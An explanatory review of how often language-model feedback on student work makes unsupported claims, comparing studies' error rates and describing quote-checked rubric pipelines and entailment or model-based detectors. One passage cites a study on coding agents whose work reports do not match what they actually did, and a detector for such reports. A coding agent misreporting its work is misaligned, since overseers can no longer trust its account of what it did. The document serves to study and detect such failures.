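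In the Munich exam, 70 students received GPT-4's comments on their own answers. Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course. These were the most common errors:

| Error in GPT-4's comments | Comments | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Used the table from an earlier exercise instead of the new one | 34 | The task and, through it, the student's work |
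| Treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children | 30 | The data |
| Showed one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another | 14 | The explanation of the method |
| Rejected "0.3021 euros" where the sample solution had "30 cents" | 10 | The verdict on the answer |
| Confused ordinal and nominal variables | 8 | The subject |
| Implied that Spearman's correlation works only for metric variables | 6 | The subject |

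Of the other 65 or so, some contained wrong German words or used English words. In others, the exam had supplied an intermediate value for students who couldn't solve the previous question, but GPT-4 did not account for that option and treated the answer as wrong.

Most of the common errors are about statistics or the task. The clearest false claim about students is in the largest group, where the example comment says that the student had "apparently used the wrong table", although the student had used the right one. If all 34 comments in that group said something similar, 1.4% of all comments misdescribed the student's work because of this mistake alone. The mistake had a single cause, so correcting how the platform passed on the table might have removed all 34.

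The 7% could be too low even as an overall error rate. One researcher, who also grades the real exam, read every comment, and a second checked only the ones the first had flagged, so any errors the first missed weren't counted. Unsupported credit is particularly easy to miss because it needn't contain a mistake about statistics.

Zhang and colleagues had two instructors rate the same responses, which gives a better idea of how much such judgements vary. In a 75-minute session of a graduate data visualisation course, 54 students wrote chart specifications while an assistant running on GPT-4o followed their code and answered questions. The researchers randomly sampled 274 questions, about half of the total, each with two responses, one giving hints and the other giving code.

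Of the 548 responses, the first instructor rated 10 as incorrect and 22 as partly correct. The second rated 8 as incorrect and 33 as partly correct. The error rate is therefore 1.5% to 1.8% counting only incorrect responses, and 5.8% to 7.5% counting partly correct ones too. The two instructors agreed on 94.7% of the responses, but some agreement would be expected by chance because both rated most responses correct. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is about 0.58 when calculated from the published counts.

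The instructors judged whether the help was correct, not whether it was grounded in what the student wrote. One of the paper's sample responses, about a missing setting in a bar chart, ends "You are making good progress." An instructor could rate the advice about the chart as correct without asking what the remark about progress was based on.

A rating of "incorrect" would include a response that reported a bug the student's code didn't have, but the study doesn't count such bugs separately. Herklotz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hellas and colleagues, which looked at beginners' requests for help with code, as evidence that models report issues that don't exist. A developer can measure how often this happens more easily for code than for essays, for example by giving the generator programs that pass a set of tests and counting the comments that report a fault. If a comment says that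 a program crashes on an empty list, the developer can run the program on an empty list. The tests need to be thorough, because otherwise the model may have found a real bug that they missed.

The lowest published rate comes from a trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform, report it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The 165 students were aged 13 to 15, and 74 of them could chat with a tutor when they answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. The platform randomly assigned each session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message before the student saw it. All 17 human tutors were qualified teachers.

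They sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including drafts with changes of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. Of the edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because a student was losing patience with more questions, and 19.5% changed the tone or persona, so the remaining quarter of drafts were not necessarily bad feedback. A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, reported as 0.1% of all drafts.

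The five errors came from a review of the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, which would have missed any error that a tutor approved. The calculation still divides those five errors by the total number of drafts. As a share of the drafts reviewed, the rate is 0.5%. An announcement by Eedi describes a "full audit" of all the AI's messages and says that tutors approved 82.3% with minimal edits or none. The paper's account of its methods doesn't support the claim of a full audit, and its approval figure is 76.4%.

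A search for factual errors would also miss most unsupported inferences. The platform gave LearnLM the misconception that usually lies behind the wrong option the student chose. A student who guessed or misread the question may not have had that misconception, and a draft that attributed it to them could still be mathematically correct. LearnLM's instructions to guide students with questions and keep its messages short reduced this risk by leaving fewer claims to get wrong. It remains unknown how often its drafts named a misconception that the student didn't have.

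Five known errors in 3,617 drafts may well be fewer than a tired teacher would make, but there is no human error rate to compare them with either. No More Marking, an education company, notes in a commentary that the trial didn't report how often the human tutors made errors, and that reliable data on teachers' basic errors in class are generally lacking.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

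The table puts the rates next to what each study counted.

| Study | Task | Model | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 50 graduate software reports | BART, further trained | Sentence | Contradiction or unverifiable addition, judged by people | 27.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | The same reports | GPT-4, prompted | Sentence | The same | 23.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | The same reports, five BART settings | BART, further trained | Sentence | Unfaithful content, judged by people | About 29% |
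| Qian and colleagues | University computing assignments | Ten models from 2025 | Comment | Conflict with the input, itself or facts, judged by a model | 0.5% to 19.5% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | Statistics mock exam | GPT-4 | Comment | Anything misleading or confusing, judged by people | 7.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chart programming in class | GPT-4o | Response to a question | Incorrect help, judged by two instructors | 1.5% to 1.8% |
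| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Mathematics tutoring by chat | LearnLM | Draft message | Factual error found among edited drafts | 0.1% |

The 200-fold difference between BART, at the top of the table, and LearnLM, at the bottom, doesn't measure their relative faithfulness. The BART study counted every unsupported sentence in comments on long reports, while the LearnLM study looked for mathematical errors in short chat messages. Guo and colleagues looked specifically for over-inference and found it in 28.3% of cases when GPT-4o commented on middle-school science answers without a reviewer. In the programming class, which also used GPT-4o, instructors rated less than 2% of responses as incorrect. Both figures could be right, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of work.

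The choice of unit alone can make a large difference. In the larger set from Jia and colleagues, about 29% of BART's sentences were unfaithful and a message had 5.7 sentences on average. If each sentence failed independently, the share of messages with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.29)^5.7 ≈ 0.86

So the same output could have a failure rate of 29% by sentence and 86% by message. The true figure for messages is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster. Suppose half the messages are on difficult reports, where 50% of sentences fail, and half are on easy ones, where 8% do. The average is still 29%, but only 68% of messages now contain a failure. If every sentence failed in some messages and none failed in the others, the rate for messages of equal length would also be 29%. Clustering is likely in this set because its 250 messages came from only 50 reports, each run through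 five settings. A report that caused BART to fail under one setting may well have done so under the others.

If researchers publish a label for each sentence and note which message the sentence came from, readers can count the messages that contain a failure instead of guessing.

A rough conversion allows a cautious comparison. If contradictions occurred independently across sentences, GPT-4's rate of 9.8% per sentence would put at least one in about a third of four-sentence messages. Qian and colleagues' reviewer flagged 1% of GPT-4.1's comments for conflicts of any kind. The gap would shrink if contradictions clustered in the same messages or the reviewer missed some conflicts, and the tasks were different, but it is large enough to suggest that newer models contradict students' work much less often. The comparison doesn't cover unverifiable additions, which the newer study may not have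 counted.

To rank two generators, a developer should run both on the same submissions and have the same people label the comments without knowing which system wrote them. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of comments that go beyond the text requires about 430 independent comments from each system. Using the same submissions for both usually reduces that number, because some of the variation between students cancels out.

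It makes sense to keep these submissions and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. The set should include correct answers, very short ones and a few strings of random letters, because a generator that does well on ordinary work may still invent a strength when there is nothing to praise. The table has no rates for models released in 2026, so it can't replace a test of a newer model.

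## Writing feedback from quoted evidence and a rubric

A developer can prevent some unsupported claims by having the model find the student's relevant sentences, judge a rubric item against them, and only then write the comment. This targets several likely causes of unsupported inference, although researchers have tested few of those causes directly.

### Likely causes

One likely cause is a prompt that requires praise even when there is nothing to praise, like the template that Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o. A second model toned down the praise for "erljhfgefb,jkh", but its instructions required it to keep the "Strength" part, so it wrote that the student had been "present to complete the task". The prompt on the Munich platform, which Herklotz and colleagues left unchanged, called for "positive, motivating language" throughout.

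Neither team ran its prompt without requiring a strength, so the effect of that requirement is unknown. Researchers could easily test it by running the same answers through the prompt with and without the requirement, then having people label the praise without knowing which version produced it. Not all prompts require a strength. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025), a study of physics essays, the prompt barred GPT-4o from giving compliments or critiques and limited it to 100 words. *Beyond Score Accuracy* leaves open whether instructing a model to vary its tone would improve its feedback.

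A model may also attribute wording from the task or rubric to the student. GPT-4o credited a student who had described only the dissolving with understanding "particle movement", perhaps because the question about the candy asked about "particle motion". Guo and colleagues suggest instead that language models miss the nuances of human language, but they tested neither explanation. A developer could test the first by adding a distinctive idea to the rubric and checking whether the model starts attributing it to students who never mentioned it.

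Earlier comments can have a similar effect if they stay in the model's input. The Munich prompt told GPT-4 to draw on previous feedback and the chat history. That may help explain why 34 comments used a table from an earlier exercise, though the platform may just have failed to supply the new one. Direct evidence of this kind of carry-over comes from outside education. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares conversations that keep the model's earlier replies with conversations that omit them. In its examples from mathematics, coding and other fields, errors spread from one reply to the next, even with GPT-5.2, and omitting the earlier replies avoided them. Starting a new conversation for each student's answer is therefore a sensible precaution.

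Unsupported complaints may also come from sample feedback, as Jia and colleagues suspected of BART's training data. Samples in a prompt could have the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, a model given five comments that ask for a test plan may ask the sixth student for one too. Changing the samples and checking whether the complaints also change would test this.

Missing or truncated input certainly causes some unsupported comments, since a model can't read the part of a screenshot that someone cropped out. The share of such comments it explains is unknown. Before generating feedback, a program can compare the length of the submission with the length of the text that reached the model, and stop if some is missing.

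Telling the model to stick to the evidence doesn't prevent every error. The Munich prompt also required it to stay "strictly focused on the provided material and student inputs", but 7.0% of the comments contained errors of some kind.

### Finding the evidence before writing

FeedbackWriter builds the search for evidence into the process. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, describe this system for economics essays at the University of Michigan, where teaching assistants approved every comment in a randomised classroom trial. For each rubric item, GPT-4o works through these steps:

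1. It lists all the sentences in which the student attempts to address the item.
2. It writes a rationale, then judges whether the item is met. The item counts as met only if every required element and term is present and accurate.
3. It writes the comment, which is praise if the item is met and otherwise a question or hint that doesn't reveal the answer. The prompt includes three sample questions from the instructors.

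The order matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. If the model gives its judgement first, it may then write a rationale to fit. If it starts with the comment, it has no list of the student's sentences to work from. Some evidence suggests that separating the steps helps. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, describes a 2024 study by Daheim and colleagues in which invented advice fell significantly when one model checked a student's reasoning step by step before a tutor model wrote a hint.

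Suppose a student submits this answer about a tax on farm water: "Almond farmers buy a lot of water for their trees. A tax on that water will make shoppers pay more for almond milk." The table shows the steps applied to this answer, with three rubric items adapted from the Michigan course. The answer and the outputs are invented.

| Rubric item | Relevant sentence | Rationale | Judgement | Comment |
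|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers demand water | "Almond farmers buy a lot of water for their trees." | Presents farmers as buyers of water | Met | You pointed out that almond farmers buy a lot of water. |
| Consumers and producers both bear the tax | "A tax on that water will make shoppers pay more for almond milk." | Covers shoppers but not the cost to producers | Not met | You wrote that shoppers will pay more. Who else might bear part of the tax? |
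| Almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption | None | No sentence mentions oat milk or another alternative | Not met | If almond milk costs more, what might shoppers buy instead? |

An ordinary prompt is most likely to go wrong on the last row. Lu and colleagues don't say what GPT-4o should do when it finds no relevant sentence, although they base the first step on research that includes questions a text can't answer. A developer should let the model return an empty list. Otherwise, it may return the closest sentence as evidence because the prompt requires some.

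If the list of quotes for a rubric item is empty, the program can mark the item "not met" itself and use a separate prompt for the comment. That prompt should allow a question about the missing idea but forbid giving credit for it or guessing why it is missing. If a student types random letters, every list should be empty, and the program can send a fixed message asking them to try again.

An empty list can also mean that the search failed. The model might overlook a sentence like "people will switch to oat milk", which expresses much of the idea of substitutes without using the word. A question is therefore safer than "You didn't mention substitutes". One comment from the Michigan course asked a student who had discussed only the market for oat milk how almond milk and alternative milks are related in consumers' choices.

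### The wording and number of rubric items

Because the pipeline follows the rubric closely, a vague item leads to unreliable judgements. One original item required "a thorough welfare analysis". The teaching assistants knew from the course what that had to cover, but a model might accept any mention of deadweight loss, the value that a market loses when it produces too much or too little. The revised item required the student to explain why deadweight loss exists and to say that it is large because the government bought the excess.

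Other revisions defined terms or allowed for different correct answers. One item was originally about farmers needing water to produce. After the revision, a student could meet it by showing that farmers demand water or by analysing them as consumers of water. Students who express the right idea in another way are then less likely to receive mistaken criticism.

Teaching assistants reversed an average of 4.74 judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.67 on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics for the improvement. The assignments also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much rewriting the rubrics contributed.

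An expert independently judged 60 essays on 35 rubric items each, which took more than 13 hours. The pipeline's GPT-4o scorer agreed with 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements, leaving about five disagreements per essay. When the scorer wrongly marks an item as met, the next step writes praise based on that mistake. Newer models did only slightly better, with 85.8% agreement for GPT-5 and 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the disagreement may come from unclear items or the expert's own judgement. With only one expert, there is no way to tell.

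Assessing each item in a separate request may also keep the judgement of one item from influencing the others. The models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* returned separate scores for several aspects of an answer, but some of those scores had correlations as high as 0.99, so they were close to one overall score reported several times. A model working that way might credit a student with an idea only because the rest of the answer was good. The study didn't test whether separate requests would solve this.

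A developer can have the model judge all 35 items but comment on only the few that matter most. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues found that when they stopped limiting models to one comment per paragraph, a much smaller share of the comments matched points that the instructors had made. This finding concerns agreement with instructors on priorities, not whether comments are grounded in the student's text, but each extra comment is also another chance to make an unsupported claim.

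### Checking that the quotes are real

An exact-quote rule lets a program enforce part of this process. For each claim, the model copies a short span from the student's answer, and the program checks that the quote appears there exactly. If it doesn't, the program rejects the comment and has the model write another. If the second attempt also fails, the program drops the claim.

The search should ignore differences in spacing, capital letters and the style of quotation marks, but not in wording. "The one in the cupboard had died" is a fair paraphrase of "The one in the cupboard died", but a program that accepts small changes needs a way to reject those that alter the meaning, such as an added "not". The prompt should tell the model to copy the student's spelling mistakes, since correcting them will make the match fail.

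The program should search for each quote only in the student's answer, because a model can easily copy a phrase from the question or rubric instead. It should also require a minimum quote length, since a single common word such as "plants" will appear in almost any answer about plants. Quoting whole sentences is safer than quoting fragments. If a student writes "Some people think plants don't need light, but they do", the fragment "plants don't need light" matches the student's words but says the opposite of what the student meant.

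Telling a model to quote the essay is a weaker safeguard than having a program enforce that rule. In *ArguLens*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an essay-scoring system whose prompt requires quotes from the essay and forbids invented measurements. They don't describe a program that checks the quotes, and they leave human ratings of the feedback to future work.

ArguLens also shows how a quoting rule can fail when other information in the prompt is wrong. A separate model labels each sentence by its role in the argument, and the feedback model's prompt states whether the essay contains both a counterclaim and a rebuttal. In tests, only about half of the counterclaim labels and about half of the rebuttal labels were correct. If both labels are wrong, the feedback model may credit the student with an argument they never made, and the instruction to quote may lead it to quote a sentence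 that seems to fit.

Two 2026 methods for training language models use similar rules. Because their "students" are models, the methods provide evidence about quoting and checking but not about classroom learning.

In the first, from *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a critic model reads a student model's wrong solution to a logic or mathematics problem alongside the correct one. It lists the errors, giving an exact quote and a reason for each. A copy of the student model then rereads the wrong solution with this critique in view, and the student learns from how the copy's predictions change. When the copy was given only the correct solution, its predictions hardly changed at the errors. This supports making the search for evidence a written step.

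The share of quotes that appeared word for word in the solution depended on the critic and the type of problem:

| Critic | Quotes found in the solution | Solutions with a quote near a real error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95–98% | 57–67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82–96% | 22–27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64–77% | 18–21% |

The smaller models often paraphrased instead of quoting, so an exact-quote rule would reject many of their comments, including some fair ones. Even a good model needs a second attempt fairly often. If 4% of quotes fail and each message contains ten quotes, about a third of messages will have at least one failure, assuming the failures are independent.

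The second method, from *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), has two models tutor each other on science questions. Before commenting on an answer, the tutor model must name a key concept from the question in the question's own words. A program drops the comment unless at least one specific word of that concept appears in the question. The rule is meant to prevent off-topic comments, such as one that discussed the density and stability of materials when the question was about a swinging system that gradually loses energy.

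The program kept 72.8% of comments in the first round of training and 74.6% in the last. Only about 2.5% failed because the concept they named wasn't in the question. Most other rejected comments named no concept or one that was too general, which means the required format caused much of the rejection.

This rule keeps comments on topic but can't show that they are true of the student. GPT-4o's remark about "different temperatures" would pass because the candy question mentions temperature. To check feedback on student work, the program has to search the student's answer instead.

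### When a true quote supports a false claim

A more basic limit of exact-quote rules is that a genuine quote may not support the comment attached to it. A program would accept GPT-4o's reply to the five-word answer because its quote is genuine, even though the remark about temperatures that follows is unsupported. Similarly, when GPT-5.2 acted as a critic, nearly all its quotes were genuine, but in a third or more of the wrong solutions, none of them came within five sentences of a known error.

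Requiring a quote for each claim, rather than one per comment, would help because the remark about temperatures would then need its own evidence. But the model could still attach the same five words to both claims, and the program would accept them twice. Catching that requires checking whether the quote supports the claim, which is what an entailment test is for.

The prompt can also reduce the risk by limiting what the comment may say after a quote. If the comment says "You wrote that shoppers will pay more" and then asks a question, the model has little opportunity to invent anything. Phrases such as "this shows that you understand" can lead the model to claim more than the quote supports, so the prompt can forbid them unless the rubric describes what counts as evidence of understanding.

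A comment can follow all these rules and still miss the student's main problem. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, models identified misconceptions in 5 to 7% of their comments on low-scoring answers, compared with 15 to 31% for instructors. The models mostly reported which expected points were present or missing. An item-by-item rubric may reinforce this pattern. A developer can add rubric items for common misconceptions and require a quote for each, but these items need particular care because a wrong diagnosis is an unsupported inference.

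### Rubrics from learning progressions

Writing a detailed rubric for every task takes time. *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (Xia, Yuruk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write the rubric from a learning progression, which describes how students' understanding of an idea typically develops and which can be used for many tasks.

The study used 207 middle-school students' written explanations from one chemistry task. The students had a table showing the volume and density of four gases and whether each could burn, and had to explain which gases could be the same substance. Gases A and D matched in density and in whether they could burn, the two properties in the table that help identify a substance. The experts' rubric had five items, such as stating that A and D could be the same and comparing their densities. The learning progression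 ran from a claim without suitable evidence to a complete explanation, and GPT-5.1 turned it into a rubric for this task.

GPT-5.1 then judged and commented on every answer twice, once with each rubric, producing 414 comments. Two people scored the comments from 0 to 2 on several qualities. Each rubric's comments averaged 2.00 for accuracy, but accuracy meant correct science and terminology, so a comment could get full marks and still credit the student with something they never wrote.

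The "responsiveness" score is more relevant because it measured whether the comment was grounded in the student's answer. It averaged 1.97 with the experts' rubric and 1.96 with the rubric from the learning progression, and the difference was not statistically significant. The published averages and spreads are consistent with 7 comments losing one point each in the first set and 8 in the second, or 3 to 4% of each set.

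These results suggest that, for this task, a rubric from a learning progression works about as well as one from experts. They don't show that either rubric prevents unsupported inference, because Xia and colleagues didn't test a version without a rubric. Guo and colleagues also gave their model a rubric for a middle-school science task, and their raters found over-inference in 28.3% of its comments. The lower rate in the newer study could come from the newer model or from its prompt, which told the model to briefly acknowledge the student's answer instead of naming a strength.

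The scorers may also have been more lenient. One student wrote that gases A and B could be the same because they "share the same properties", which the table contradicts. A comment that began "You're on the right track thinking about 'properties'" got full marks. It quoted the student's word correctly, but a stricter scorer might not accept one word as evidence that the student was on the right track. The two scorers gave the same responsiveness score to 98.8% of the comments they both checked, but nearly all the scores were perfect, so the researchers couldn't calculate kappa. Only one scorer checked each of the remaining comments.

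## Automatic checks of a finished comment

Before a student sees a comment, a program can check it against the student's work and pass or fail it without changing the wording. The platform can then drop a failed comment, send it to a teacher or have the generator try again. Some systems also have a model rewrite the comment, but a pass-or-fail verdict is easier to test because it can be compared directly with a person's label.

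The check that takes the least work is searching the student's work for the exact quotes in the comment, which *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) also suggests for feedback on code. A genuine quote may not support the claim attached to it, so a fuller check has to compare the meaning of the claim with what the student wrote.

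### How an entailment test works

An entailment test asks whether one text, the premise, would make another text, the hypothesis, true. To check feedback, the program uses the student's work as the premise and each sentence or claim in the comment as a hypothesis:

1. It splits the comment. A small model can do this well. When Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano their annotators' instructions, its boundaries matched the agreed human ones about as closely as the annotators had matched each other.
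2. It pairs each piece with the student's work and passes the pair to a model trained on many labelled pairs of texts.
3. The model gives a probability to each of three answers: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which the literature calls "neutral".
4. The program compares the probability of entailment with a cut-off and returns a verdict.

The three answers match the labels a person would use. The student's sentence "The one in the cupboard died" entails "the plant in the cupboard died", so that claim is supported. The student's sentence contradicts "the plant in the cupboard grew". It is neutral about "your experiment was well controlled", so that claim is an unverifiable addition.

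This test suits plain reports of what the student wrote, but not much of what teachers say. "You did not say what plants use light for" is true of the two sentences about the cupboard plant, but neither sentence states it. Taken literally, the comment would therefore be labeled neutral, just as an invented claim would be. The program can instead search for a passage that does say what plants use light for, and accept the complaint only if it finds none. But if the search misses such a passage, the program will accept a false complaint.

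Advice is even harder to check. "Relabel your graph" is neither true nor false, so no text can entail it. The program first has to write out the claim that the advice implies, as a human labeller would, and it can make mistakes in this step too.

Praise causes a different problem. Few students describe the merits of their own work, so the test tends to label deserved praise as neutral. The test also treats everything in the premise as true, so if a student writes "our tests are thorough", this entails "your tests are thorough" even if the tests are thin. Similarly, "I now understand photosynthesis" would support a comment crediting the student with understanding it.

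Long submissions may not fit into the model. The usual remedy is to split the work into chunks, test each claim against every chunk and keep the highest entailment score. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports that, in text models had written from source documents, this score averaged 0.578 for grounded sentences and 0.264 for unsupported ones. The difference is clear, but with an average of 0.578, many grounded sentences must have scored low. Chunking also separates passages that belong together. If a comment says that the conclusion conflicts with the introduction, no single chunk contains the evidence.

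### An early test on feedback

Jia and colleagues tested two automatic detectors on their 1,430 labelled sentences about software reports, about 29% of which were unfaithful. One was an entailment model, a version of BART trained on general sentence pairs. The other was GPT-3.5, which received the report, the feedback and one worked example and had to mark each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers tested both models unchanged, then again after training them further on the human labels.

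They measured performance with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful sentences that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. It can also be calculated for the faithful sentences, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

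The separate scores for each class matter because a useless detector can do well on the larger class. With this mix of sentences, a program that labeled every sentence faithful would be right 71% of the time, with an F1 of 83% on faithful sentences and 0 on unfaithful ones.

The last two columns show estimates, based on the published class scores, of how each detector would classify 100 sentences if 29 were unfaithful.

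| Detector | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | Macro-F1 | Caught, out of 29 | False alarms, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, untuned | 76.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 70.8 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 18 | 26 |
| Entailment model, tuned | 85.4 | 54.0 | 69.8 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, tuned | 86.9 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 13 | 4 |

The detector with the best macro-F1, 72.1, probably still missed more than half of the unfaithful sentences. Tuning seems to have helped GPT-3.5 mainly by making it flag fewer sentences. Its false alarms fell from about 26 to 4, but the number of unfaithful sentences it caught also fell, from about 18 to 13. More unfaithful sentences would therefore have reached students, even though macro-F1 rose by 12 points. These estimates are rough because the 95% intervals on the unfaithful scores extend 5 to 7 points either way, and the intervals overlap too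 much to establish which tuned detector was better.

Even these scores may be too high. All the sentences came from five versions of BART's feedback on the same reports, and Jia and colleagues don't say how they split the sentences between tuning and testing. If feedback on the same report was used for both, the tuned detectors had already seen near copies of some test sentences. The detectors may also have learned patterns in BART's feedback, such as frequent criticism of test plans, which would help less with another generator.

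The labels may have been a little imprecise. The worked example in the GPT-3.5 prompt marks "This is a good thing" as unfaithful, although that sentence hardly claims anything. Jia and colleagues concluded that neither detector was reliable enough for practical use. Both models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

### Newer detectors

Current models are far better at reading than GPT-3.5, but researchers have tested most newer faithfulness detectors on text other than feedback. According to *FaithLens* (2025), detectors designed for one task, such as checking summaries, often work poorly on others. *FaithLens* presents a general detector that explains each verdict so users can find the error.

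*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) deals with a problem closer to feedback. Coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks and report what they did, sometimes write reports that don't match the record. The study's detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with an excerpt and a reason. This format would suit feedback because a teacher could look at the excerpt without rereading the whole essay.

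A detector's cut-off should also be chosen using labelled feedback of the kind that the system will check. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a detector on 6,921 claims from answers that models had written using retrieved documents. People had marked the unsupported passages. Given one unsupported and one supported claim at random, the detector ranked them correctly about 88% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but 1,549 of the 2,584 claims it flagged were false alarms. A developer who copied that cut-off would discard about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones, and the ratio would be worse where unsupported claims are rarer.

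Some evidence suggests that training on feedback helps. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained small models to choose the best of several generated comments on an essay. One of these models uses an entailment test with an unusual premise, the rubric's description of the level the essay received. Three education experts compared pairs of comments and chose the one that better diagnosed the essay's quality. A model trained on general entailment pairs matched 67.1% of their choices, and the same model trained on rubrics and feedback matched 83.5%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, matched 68.2% with its best prompt.

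The model doesn't read the essay during this test, so the test shows only whether a comment fits the grade. If the description of the level mentions "relevant examples", a comment could praise examples that the student never gave and still pass. A separate specificity score does use the essay, but it is higher for comments that quote more of it, so a comment that attaches a false claim to a genuine quote could score well.

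Even so, experts found comments with higher combined scores more faithful to the essay. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments for each essay and criterion, and the experts rated the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The highest-scoring comments averaged 3.62 and the lowest-scoring 1.53. Comparing the best of eight with the worst exaggerates the benefit, since a platform without the check would send an ordinary comment, not the worst one.

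Using several models as judges doesn't remove the errors they share. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, three small models judged whether comments on essays were accurate and relevant. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reviewed the 37,056 comments they disagreed about and overturned the majority verdict on more than a quarter of them. People reviewed 5,000 of these reversals and agreed with 96% of them.

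But the researchers kept every unanimous verdict. By their final count, 100.0% of the comments that GPT-5.2 wrote with an ordinary prompt were accurate, compared with 88.6% of the teachers' comments. A comment with an error would still count as accurate if all three small judges missed the error, so GPT-5.2 may have misread some essays despite the 100% result.

### A rubric check for anchored feedback

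Instead of testing each sentence for entailment, a developer can give a model a rubric and ask it to judge the comment as a whole. Learning Commons' *Student Response Anchor*, released in June 2026 for developers of educational software, does this with GPT-5.4. It takes only the student's text and the feedback, then judges whether the feedback has three features:

- It refers specifically to the student's work.
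- It is not generic or made from a template.
- It responds to an accurate understanding of what the student wrote.

The evaluator marks each feature as met or not met, with a reason. It also gives an overall score of 1 or 0 and suggests how to improve the feedback.

In the published example, a student writes that some people see AI pets as a good substitute for real ones, because AI pets could help in the home. The feedback agrees with this reason and asks for other details from the article. It gets a 1 and meets all three features because it repeats the student's reason accurately and builds on it.

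The evaluator's explanation describes the whole sentence as the student's own claim, even though the sentence begins "Some people think". Learning Commons tested its feedback evaluators on exercises in which students complete a sentence after "because", so the opening words may have come from the exercise. An evaluator given only the student's text and the feedback can't determine whether they did. This does no harm here, but it would if the feedback praised the student for a phrase the exercise had supplied.

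The single score also combines different faults. "Good start! Add more detail" would get a 0 for being generic, although it says almost nothing about the student's work that could be false. "You said AI pets are cheaper to feed" would get a 0 because the student never said that. Only the second comment is an unsupported inference, so anyone measuring unsupported inferences needs the label for accurate understanding as well as the score. Learning Commons reports accuracy only for the overall score, so the reliability of that label is unknown.

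The accuracy figure comes from a very small test. Experts had labelled 64 pairs of student text and feedback, and the developers used 40 of them to improve the prompt, leaving 24 for the test. The evaluator matched the experts on 19 of the 24 (79%), one more than the original prompt (75%). The 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 24 runs from about 60% to 91%. Macro-F1 rose from 73% to 79%. Learning Commons says the figures are only directional.

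A judge that scores a whole comment at once may also miss an unsupported claim when the rest of the comment is accurate. GPT-4o's reply about the candy quoted the student's five words correctly before adding the remark about temperatures, and a judge could reasonably find that reply specific and responsive. Asking the judge to list every claim about the student before scoring the comment might reduce this risk, but the published test didn't include this step.

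Learning Commons has validated the evaluator only for grades 8 and 9 and for these short completions. It warns that scores can vary between runs, especially in borderline cases, and advises against using them for grading. Running the check several times would show which verdicts are unstable but would not correct a mistake the model makes every time. The evaluator now appears as Learning Commons' *Student Response Specificity*, with the exact version of GPT-5.4 listed. Developers should keep to that version or retest, because another model may give different scores.

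Some scores with similar names don't test accuracy. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) uses an "essay-groundedness" prompt with instructions to rate how specific feedback on Estonian essays is and not to judge correctness. The comment "You wrote that the plant in the cupboard grew taller" could score high even if the student wrote that it died.

### A rubric for comments on code explanations

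A broader rubric needs similar care. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) scored comments on students' plain-English explanations of what a piece of code does, from an introductory Python course. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on 90 student answers, and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote another 90. Three researchers scored all 360 without knowing whether a person or the model had written them, and o1 scored them too.

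The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. The table gives the range of kappas between pairs of researchers and between each researcher and o1. This version of kappa penalises two-point disagreements more than one-point disagreements.

| Criterion | Bearing on grounding | Researchers with each other | Researchers with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is correct | 0 for praising something wrong or absent | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
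| Identifies a problem | 0 for calling something correct wrong | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Guides improvement | Indirect: 0 for a misleading suggestion | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Conceals the answer | None | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Uses conversational language | None | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |

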